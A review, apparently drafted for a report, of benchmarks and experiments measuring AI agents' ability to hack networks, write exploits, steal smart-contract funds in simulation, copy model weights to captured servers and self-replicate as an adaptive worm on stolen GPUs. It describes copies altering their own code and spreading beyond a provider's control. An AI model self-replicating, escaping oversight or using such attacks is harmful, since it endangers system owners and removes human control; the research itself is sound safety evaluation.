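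AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which is within AISI's range of costs for a single capture-the-flag attempt a year earlier. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

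### Someone still has to pick the right answer

With four attempts at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 260 of the 262 program versions at least once, a pass@4 of 99.2%. A private grader determined this score by checking every attempt afterwards, and the agents got no verdict while they worked.

On 191 versions, all four attempts were right, so it wouldn't matter which one a user chose. On 69 versions, some attempts were right and others wrong, and a user choosing at random would be right 57% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, choosing at random would give 88%, the same as making a single attempt. The three extra attempts add 11 points only if the user can recognise a right answer.

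Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could choose among its own attempts. Some of the errors may occur because the model doesn't know what counts as success. In the malware tasks, the agent had to undo the effects of a malicious program without damaging the user's data. Adding one sentence that explained how the grader judged the clean-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%.

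Unlike a capture-the-flag task, reverse engineering often has no built-in check, so a plausible but wrong account of a program may cause no visible error until someone builds on it. A failed exploit could then reveal the mistake, but the agent would have to go through the loop again.

### What a score at one budget can tell an evaluator

If an agent's success rate is still rising when its tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what it can do in that test. For example, AISI tested GPT-5.5 on the six longest tasks in its set, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

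Small budgets also make estimates of progress too low. AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's later analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI had described for this set takes 12 hours. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those tasks.

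AISI therefore recommends that evaluators report a curve of success against compute instead of a single score, and state any limits on tokens, turns, time and money. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its compute grows. A curve helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. But it is expensive to produce, since the hardest tasks need many repeats at tens of millions of tokens each, and researchers can't yet reliably predict success at large budgets from results at small ones.

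Small token caps are still useful for tracking progress. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because it makes models comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. But the result of such a test is not a sound estimate of the most a model could do.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

If running a model for longer can make up for less training, rules based on training compute may miss some dangerous systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. A developer could try to stay below such a limit and run the model for longer instead.

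Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used published benchmark results to estimate how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) more inference compute to reach the same score. In the main example, a set of graduate-level science questions, models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models with ten times the training did with 111,300. Those token counts differ by a factor of about 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude), so the increase needed may be somewhat smaller than 25 times. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of between 10 and 100 times.

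Using more tokens can make up for less training only over a limited range. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any budget. The number of tokens needed to make up for less training also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one on some easier benchmarks.

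None of these benchmarks measured hacking, and the groups of models in the main comparison may have differed in more than training compute. If long attacks resemble the harder benchmarks, a small model would need more than 25 times the tokens and might never catch up. Models E and F gained almost nothing beyond one million tokens, so an attacker may not always be able to close the gap by buying more tokens.

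Falling prices help attackers. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 by a more cautious calculation. At those rates, a 25-fold difference in cost would disappear in nine months to a year for someone free to switch to newer models.

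## Benchmarks that ask agents for a working exploit

An exploit-writing task gives the agent an input that crashes a program but does not yet take control of it, which is the point where the novice in the threat model got stuck. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that works against a running copy of the software, and it gets feedback from every run. Many older benchmarks stopped at the crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a crash shows that an attacker can reach a flaw, but not that the attacker could do any harm with it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the older tests had also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

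### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws that developers have since patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries; 185 are in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser; and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

For each task, the agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and the compiled program with its launch script, but not the patch. It can experiment on its own copy of the program and then attack another copy on a separate machine, which it can reset at any time. That machine holds a newly generated flag, a hidden string that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

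An agent succeeds if it submits the flag and another AI agent, acting as judge, confirms from the trajectory that the exploit used the flaw in the task. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The average cost of an attempt ranged from $3.40 for Claude Opus 4.7 to $34.55 for GPT-5.5, with no figure for Claude Mythos Preview. In the main test, Wang and colleagues turned off the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit and ran the models without safety filters under approved-access programmes. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

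| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All successes | Flags captured | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
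| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13%. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

The successful runs involved a lot of trial and error. Mythos Preview's took about 225 model calls and 55 minutes on average. In one of GPT-5.4's successes, the agent ran the input supplied with the task and found that it crashed only a debugging version of V8, producing a harmless error on the normal version. The agent then worked out the cause of the fault and found a variant that did affect the normal version. Its later attempt to read the flag directly failed on the remote machine, so it got the flag by a longer route. When the researchers turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit this flaw.

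Poor feedback may be one reason kernel tasks were so hard. A kernel crash leaves little information behind, and watching a kernel while it runs takes special equipment or software. But Wang and colleagues list other causes, such as flaws that depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Some models did badly because they stopped too soon, so a low score does not necessarily show a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. It often gave up after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable, and it averaged 54 model calls per task, compared with 286 for Opus 4.6.

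When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and the stronger Mythos Preview up to six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. All the two-hour runs together solved 190 different tasks, and adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Some of that increase may come from the extra attempts rather than the extra time.

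GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average, but by a rough estimate, its spending on the whole benchmark, including failed runs, was $259 per success. The estimate for GPT-5.4 is about $423, even though each of its attempts cost less. An attacker who could tell in advance which flaws were exploitable would pay less.

Turning on the defences eliminated most of the exploits. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them (29%), and GPT-5.5 still solved 21 of 120 (18%). The four weakest models solved none. The researchers repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved, so these figures don't show how the models would have done with the defences on from the start for every task.

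### Capturing the flag with the wrong flaw

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes because in the other 69 cases it exploited a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of its captures (43%).

Wang and colleagues read some of the trajectories and found two explanations. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw would not lead to a working exploit and looked for others by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program large numbers of varied inputs to see what broke.

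The flag shows that an agent has broken in but not how, so on its own it would mislead a company that wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. But an attacker usually doesn't care which flaw worked, so the number of flags is arguably the better measure for estimating misuse. It puts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 much closer together than the number of successes does.

Deciding which flaw an exploit used required a less reliable checker, an AI judge. The researchers compared two such judges with human experts on 58 trajectories. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two of the 28 it should have rejected. Only the Opus-based judge scored Mythos Preview, because Anthropic ran that part of the experiment. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which would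 not change the ranking.

### Newer models and older flaws

Later scores on ExploitGym are much higher, but they are hard to compare with the original ones. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* reports OpenAI's figures of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Wang and colleagues measured 13.4% for GPT-5.5, which would rise only to 23.4% if every captured flag counted. Differences in the set-up, such as time limits or scaffolds, could explain the gap. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's launch, gives it a score of 42.4%. This is well above both OpenAI's and Wang and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.5, but only modestly above the score for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

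ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, software checks for 16 capabilities on the way from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. The checks for higher-level capabilities run the exploit several times under randomised conditions, which catches exploits that worked by luck. In May 2026, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code with 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to run arbitrary code did so with two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold.

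A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze. Familiarity with the older flaws probably explains some of the difference, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and 20 is a small sample. The lower score doesn't rule out real skill. On the new version, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days while doing so.

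### Smart contracts: a target that anyone can copy

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds and transfers cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. Its code and balances are usually public. A researcher or a thief can copy the blockchain as it stood at a given moment, run an attack on the copy, and see whether the attack made money. Few other targets give such good feedback, because the copy behaves like the original, the test takes little time, and failures have no consequences.

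*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that uses this feedback. The agent reads the contract, writes an exploit and runs it on a copy of the blockchain. It then learns whether the attempt was profitable, what happened at each stage and why the contract rejected a transaction, if it did. The agent can make up to five attempts, each with the record of the earlier ones.

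In one case, the contract rejected the agent's first attempt because the agent lacked permission. The second attempt got past that obstacle and obtained tokens, but the agent found no market to sell them in. On the third attempt, it redeemed the tokens through the contract's system and made a simulated profit of 2.36 ether, worth about $3,900.

Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025, with two separate runs of each model on each contract. Their results allow us to compare a second attempt made with feedback to one made from scratch, a comparison missing from the ablation experiments on hacking agents. In the table, "two fresh attempts" is the share of contracts that a model exploited on the first attempt of at least one of its two runs.

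| Model | One attempt | Two fresh attempts | Two attempts with feedback | Five attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 13.9% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 23.6% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.9% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 MoE | 4.2% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 15.3% |

Every model did at least as well with feedback as with a fresh start. The advantage was large only for o3-pro, the strongest model, at 12.5 percentage points. The others gained about four points or less, which could easily be chance with 36 contracts. The strongest model's larger gain fits the pattern in code repair, where better models lost less from seeing their failed attempts. A second attempt with feedback also gave the agent another chance to look up information, so the error message may not account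 for the whole gain.

After the second attempt, the gains were smaller. Averaged over the six models, the second attempt added 9.7 points, the third 3.7, the fourth 5.1 and the fifth 2.8. Most models were still improving when they reached the limit of five attempts. Repeating the whole process also helped. o3-pro exploited 18 of the 36 contracts in one run and 23 in at least one of two runs.

A1's headline success rate of 63% is the share of 27 contracts from an existing benchmark that any of the six models exploited in any run. Each contract faced up to 12 runs. A run cost $3.59 on average with o3-pro and about three cents with the cheapest models.

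### Simulated theft, priced in dollars

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, released SCONE-bench, which has 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write an exploit. A run succeeds if the exploit increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, a threshold meant to exclude trivial trading profits. Ten models, with up to eight runs each per contract, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%).

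Those attacks were public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them (56%). The similar success rate suggests that memorization was not the main reason for the results, although the newer contracts could also have been easier to exploit.

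Xiao and colleagues then looked for unknown flaws in 2,849 recently launched contracts, still in simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each ran once on every contract and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, leaving a profit of only $218, because nearly all of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. The profit check rejected those failures automatically, so no one had to review them. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

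Newer models do better. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January. With eight runs per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The number of contracts exploited is a steadier measure of skill than the dollar total, which depends heavily on a few rich targets. In the original study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value that agents took from contracts exploited after the training cutoff.

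Agents had a lower success rate on a larger benchmark, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 541 real incidents and tested exploitation on 200 of them. The best combination of agent and model scored 43.7% on exploitation. The best scores on two defensive tasks were lower, at 37.5% for detecting flaws and 23.4% for repairing them. Exploitation has the simplest check of the three, because the attack either makes money or doesn't. This may have contributed to its higher score, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Codex with GPT-5.5, the agent that made the most simulated money, cost $2.39 per case.

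Smart contracts are a favourable case for attackers, and the simulations add some further advantages. SCONE-bench starts the agent with a million units of currency, while a real attacker would have to own or borrow whatever the attack required. On a live blockchain, someone else may also carry out the attack first.

### Finding the weak service on 300 servers

ExploitGym and the smart-contract tests specify which program the agent should attack. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a server's network address and asked them to take control of the server.

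The researchers chose 30 known flaws in open-source software from 2015 to 2025. They built ten servers for each flaw, 300 in all. Five of the ten ran the vulnerable program beside one program with no known flaws, and the other five ran it beside three. The agent had two scanning tools and Metasploit, a widely used toolkit with ready-made exploits for many known flaws. It could take up to 40 steps or 40 minutes, and it succeeded if it gained a working command line on the server. Each of 19 models had three trials per server and needed to succeed in only one.

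Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro achieved the highest rate on the 150 simpler servers and scored 68.7% on the other 150. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on both. Adding two more secure programs lowered the average success rate across all models by less than three percentage points. But the 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, so the scores are less precise than the number of servers suggests.

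Agents mostly chose and configured existing exploits rather than writing new ones. This is easier than what ExploitGym requires, but it still depends on execution feedback. In one run, Qwen3-235B failed three times against the wrong program before it moved to the right one. It then tried an unsuitable exploit twice, switched to another, and got an error because a network port was already in use. It changed the port and gained access.

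In other runs, agents that chose the wrong exploit often kept adjusting its settings instead of trying a different one, a pattern that resembles anchoring. Luo and colleagues attribute 42% of failures to agents using their tools badly and 46% to limits of the tools. For at least one of the flaws, Metasploit had no exploit, so an agent that relied on Metasploit could not succeed.

The toolkit could also make up for gaps in a model's knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's training data ended in January 2025, but it exploited a flaw disclosed that April by identifying the program and finding a matching exploit in Metasploit. Excluding information about known flaws from a model's training data would therefore offer little protection if the agent's tools contain it.

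### Conditions that a real attacker may not have

None of these benchmarks has a defender who watches the server, blocks the agent or repairs the flaw during a run. Luo and colleagues note that real networks often have active defences and decoy systems, and that gaining a command line on one server is only the start of a larger attack.

The agents also get more information about their targets than many attackers would have. ExploitGym supplies the exact program and the script that launches it, and ExploitBench supplies the patch, which shows where the flaw is. An outside attacker may not know the version or settings. Luo and colleagues withheld such details, and some otherwise suitable attacks failed because they relied on a program that the server didn't have. The agents had no way to tell this in advance, and some ran out of time trying alternatives.

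Failed attempts on these benchmarks use up only time and computation. An ExploitGym agent can crash the target and reset it, and Luo and colleagues counted a model as successful if it got in once in three trials. *SCONE-bench* scores a model on its best of eight runs. A live system may allow only one attempt, so an attacker needs an exploit that works reliably. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which repeated an attack on one target 400 times, observes that earlier studies measured whether a model can succeed, not how consistently. In one sign that reliability is within reach, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit on ExploitBench that worked almost every time, for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time.

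Models may also have seen the flaws in training. ExploitGym reduces this risk by restricting internet access and having the judge look for copies of public exploits. Most of its tasks have no complete public solution, but some of the kernel flaws come from a competition in which people submitted working exploits.

In other respects the scores may be too low, because Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt, the same general instructions and no specialised hacking tools. Some models also refused tasks, including GPT-5.4, which refused 36. Agents can sometimes succeed without starting from a known flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved over a third of Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware, which have no planted flaws and no set route to the goal. Some of those challenges required the agent to find a new flaw to exploit.

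## Test-network experiments in which agents deploy what they built

Exploit benchmarks usually end when the agent reads a hidden string or gains a command line on one machine. An attacker would still have to install software there, keep it running and often move to other machines. In 2026, three research groups tested whether agents could do this work on machines the groups controlled.

### Copying a language model to another server

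In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a server and set up a working language model on it. They tracked eight milestones, four of which cover the break-in: finding a web application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining administrator control. The other four cover deployment: finding the model's files, copying its weights (the trained parameters), starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the copy.

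The four open Qwen models had to copy their own weights. The six Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they had to copy the weights of the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen runs tested self-replication in the strict sense, but all ten models needed similar deployment skills.

The table shows the share of runs that reached the main milestones. The first four columns of figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and the last column counts refusals as failures.

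| Model | Administrator control | Weights copied | Software started | Copy answered | Copy answered, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
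| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most failures came after the break-in. Excluding refusals, the ten models made 428 runs, gained administrator control in 356 (83%) and produced a working copy in 78 (18%). Of the 350 runs that failed, 72 did so before the agent gained control, 170 between gaining control and copying the weights, 80 between copying the weights and starting the software, and 28 after the software started.

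Between generations, the Claude and GPT models also improved almost entirely at deployment. Opus 4 gained control in every run but rarely copied the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and started the software, but got an answer in only 6 of the 26 runs that reached that point. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, completed the task in 29 of 36 runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 broke in about equally often, but only GPT-5.4 produced a working copy. By contrast, Qwen3.6-35B gained control more than twice as often as its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B.

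Some of the Qwen models' failures came from their scaffold, which required the agent that broke in to launch a second agent for the deployment. Qwen3.5-122B did so in only half of the runs where it gained control. The Claude and GPT models did everything in one session, so the table doesn't compare open and commercial models under the same conditions.

### Refusals

The success rate excluding refusals estimates what a model can do once it accepts the task, while the rate including them estimates how often these particular prompts led to a working copy. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate is 33% excluding refusals and 15% including them. Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40, so its two rates are closer together.

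The same model's refusals also varied by target. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues think many of the refusals against the third were caused by its name, which appeared in the prompt. For open models, the rate without refusals is the better guide to misuse, since anyone running one can train it not to refuse.

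### Copies that make further copies

For a worm to keep spreading, each copy must be able to repeat the process. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B by saving the server an agent had set up and attacking another server from it. Without refusals, the agent succeeded on the first server 19% of the time, the second 9% and the third 6%. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each server would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. The decline was in deployment, because the agent gained control of the second and third servers in 94% and 96% of runs, more often than it did the first.

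In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a chain without human help, from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India. It used a different flaw each time, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy ran on the server it had just captured.

This shows that an unbroken chain is possible, but Air and colleagues don't give a success rate for it. If each step had succeeded 33% of the time, as in the model's main test, all three would succeed in about 4% of attempts.

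### Why deployment gives weaker feedback than debugging

Feedback during deployment is often slower than in debugging, and harder to interpret.

In Air and colleagues' experiments, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent working on one machine could make only 24 to 48 full attempts a day. The largest Qwen model's weights alone were about 119 gigabytes. A long wait can also end a run before any result arrives. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the second agent's work to transfers that timed out and records that outgrew the context window.

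Some failures produce no error message. In 20 Opus 4.5 runs, for example, the software started but the copied model never answered. The agent finds such a fault only if it sends the copy a test question and waits for the reply. Even a correct reply doesn't show that the copy will keep running.

Feedback can also mislead an agent if an earlier attempt has changed the machine. In the worm experiment described below, some correct exploits failed because the target program had stopped responding, probably after another copy of the worm attacked it. An agent that sees only the failure may discard an exploit that would have worked on a fresh machine.

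A fix for one machine may not work on the next. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. An agent using a 9-billion-parameter model got another language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

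Agents can recover some of the lost feedback by keeping a record of what went wrong. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anthropic study, says that passing debugging notes from one copy to the next raised the deployment success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. It adds that GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, spread a smaller model to all eight machines on a test network in four of five runs, and to seven in the other. These tests were simplified, however, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps.

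### A worm that adapts to each machine

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws those exploits target stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that instead uses a language model to plan its attack on each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who built it at the University of Toronto and other institutions, withheld many details of its design to make misuse harder.

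The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one exploitable flaw. The model was an unmodified open model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. Guan and colleagues started each seven-day run with one copy of the worm. Over 15 runs, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Some chains of copies reached seven generations.

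Individual attempts failed much more often than these totals suggest.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | – | 100% |
| Flaw identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Administrator control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| New copy launched | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The main obstacle here was the exploit rather than deployment. In 66% of the cases where the agent identified the flaw but failed to gain control, its exploit contained an error. Deployment went better than in Air and colleagues' study, probably because the task was easier. The new copy usually didn't need its own language model, and scripts handled much of the routine installation, leaving the agent to deal with exceptions.

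The worm spread widely despite these failures because each new copy made fresh attempts on the remaining machines. Part of the spread therefore came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from earlier failures. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) lists success rates for individual machines in an appendix, ranging from 15 successes in 15 attempts to one in 54.

Some copies also changed their own code, so the researchers could not rely on the worm's logs. They logged in to each machine separately to confirm what had happened.

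### What adaptation added

Guan and colleagues did not run a fixed worm on the same network, so they have no direct measure of what adaptation added. A fairer comparison than a single-exploit worm would be a fixed program with a large library of exploits and a script for choosing among them. The 33 machines had many different flaws, so a worm with one exploit would have reached very few of them.

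The experiment does suggest that even that program would struggle with general weaknesses, such as poor configuration or badly protected passwords, which look different on every system. About half of the worm's targets had weaknesses of this kind. Once the agent had identified the flaw, its average success rate was 55% on these machines and 52% on machines with catalogued software flaws. On the catalogued flaws, the agent did about as well without ready-made exploits from Metasploit, the hacking toolkit that Luo and colleagues gave their agents.

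The worm could also use information published after its model's training. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and the agent gained control of them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) after the scaffold supplied public information about the flaws. A conventional worm would need its operator to add a new exploit. The information for two of the three flaws included instructions for exploiting them, so the results show that the agent could apply published work but don't establish that it could devise an exploit from a description alone.

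### Running on stolen compute

The worm is also designed to avoid paying for compute. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install its language model and plan further attacks there, including those by copies on machines without a GPU. Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection would then cost the attacker nothing. Until now, attackers have had to choose between tailoring an attack to each target, which takes expensive expert time, and releasing a cheap worm that works only against particular flaws. An adaptive worm could tailor its attacks at low cost. No AI company could stop it by closing an account, because the model would run on the captured machines.

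If attempts are free, an attacker no longer loses money on failed ones. Failures still take time, and each one gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the worm's compute from a shared pool of 30 GPUs because they didn't have enough hardware to put GPUs in every copy of the network. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the worm could support itself on captured compute. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single captured GPU.

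They tested the missing step separately, giving the agent administrator access to machines with GPUs. The agent installed the model and launched a working copy of the worm in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% when the copy could use a model running elsewhere. Air and colleagues combined these steps in a demonstration across four countries, in which each copy of Qwen used the captured server's own GPU to attack the next server. The researchers had chosen these servers for their hardware.

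Air and colleagues expect that the worm's main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right GPUs. Only five of the 33 machines in its test network were meant to have GPUs. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory for their model, but the estimate does not show how many are on poorly protected networks.

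Cheaper hardware is a possible but slow alternative. 华尔街见闻 reports that researchers in the Anthropic study ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android television boxes that cost $55 each. People set up the boxes, and the model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm on such devices might take days to double in number.

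### How far the results apply to real networks

The test conditions limit the conclusions about break-ins more than those about deployment. Air and colleagues gave the agent the address of an undefended server with one easy flaw. The server's web application exposed login details for the whole machine, which the researchers say is rare in practice. Once the agent had control, it still had to move large files, install software and get a model running on a real GPU. Those tasks would be much the same on a real server if nobody interfered.

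Vulnerable machines would also be harder to find on a real network. Every machine on the test network had a planted flaw, and Guan and colleagues' worm made about three attempts for every new copy. If only one attempt in ten went to a vulnerable machine and nothing else changed, the worm would need about 31 attempts per copy. The test network also let every machine connect to every other, while many companies divide their networks into separate parts.

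Neither study included defenders, so no one was removing copies of the worms. Outside such tests, a worm keeps growing only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. The adaptive worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Conventional worms can spread much faster, so defenders would have more time to respond to this one, which also made no attempt to hide. They might still not stop it in time, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

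Outside experts also noted that the targets were artificial. One of them, O'Reilly, said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that he knew of no malware that had copied a local language model in this way outside a laboratory. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI systems spreading on their own. For that kind of misuse, an agent can keep running on the attacker's computer and install a much smaller program on the target instead of a language model. This avoids the steps where most of Air and colleagues' runs failed.

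Stronger models than the ones in these tests are also now available. Guan and colleagues used a small open model from 2025, and Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the scaffold to the open models. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman predicted that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of the year, if such models kept improving at their past rate.

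## Demonstrations on real software

Researchers planted the flaws on the test networks, so every target was sure to have one. In a demonstration on real software, they run an agent on a widely used program, often without knowing whether the agent can find or exploit a flaw in it, and publish what worked.

An agent's successful attack on real software is strong evidence that the attack is possible, because nobody simplified the target and the software's maker can confirm the flaw by fixing it. Published successes are weak evidence of how often agents succeed, because researchers choose which results to publish and may not mention the targets the agent failed to attack. The people running the agents are usually experts, so a success may also depend on help that a novice could not give.

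Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox flaws that Anthropic had already reported to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced a working exploit in two cases. Anthropic also reported the failures, and without them the model would have looked far more reliable than it was.

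Expert help is harder to measure. In Hacktron's first-hand account, *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, the model tried 27 approaches that failed, over 22 sessions, before it found one that worked. The operator already knew how to exploit one flaw that the model could not exploit. After enough wasted sessions, he stopped letting the model choose which flaw to work on, whereas a novice might not have known when to step in.

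### Five attacks from an unreleased model

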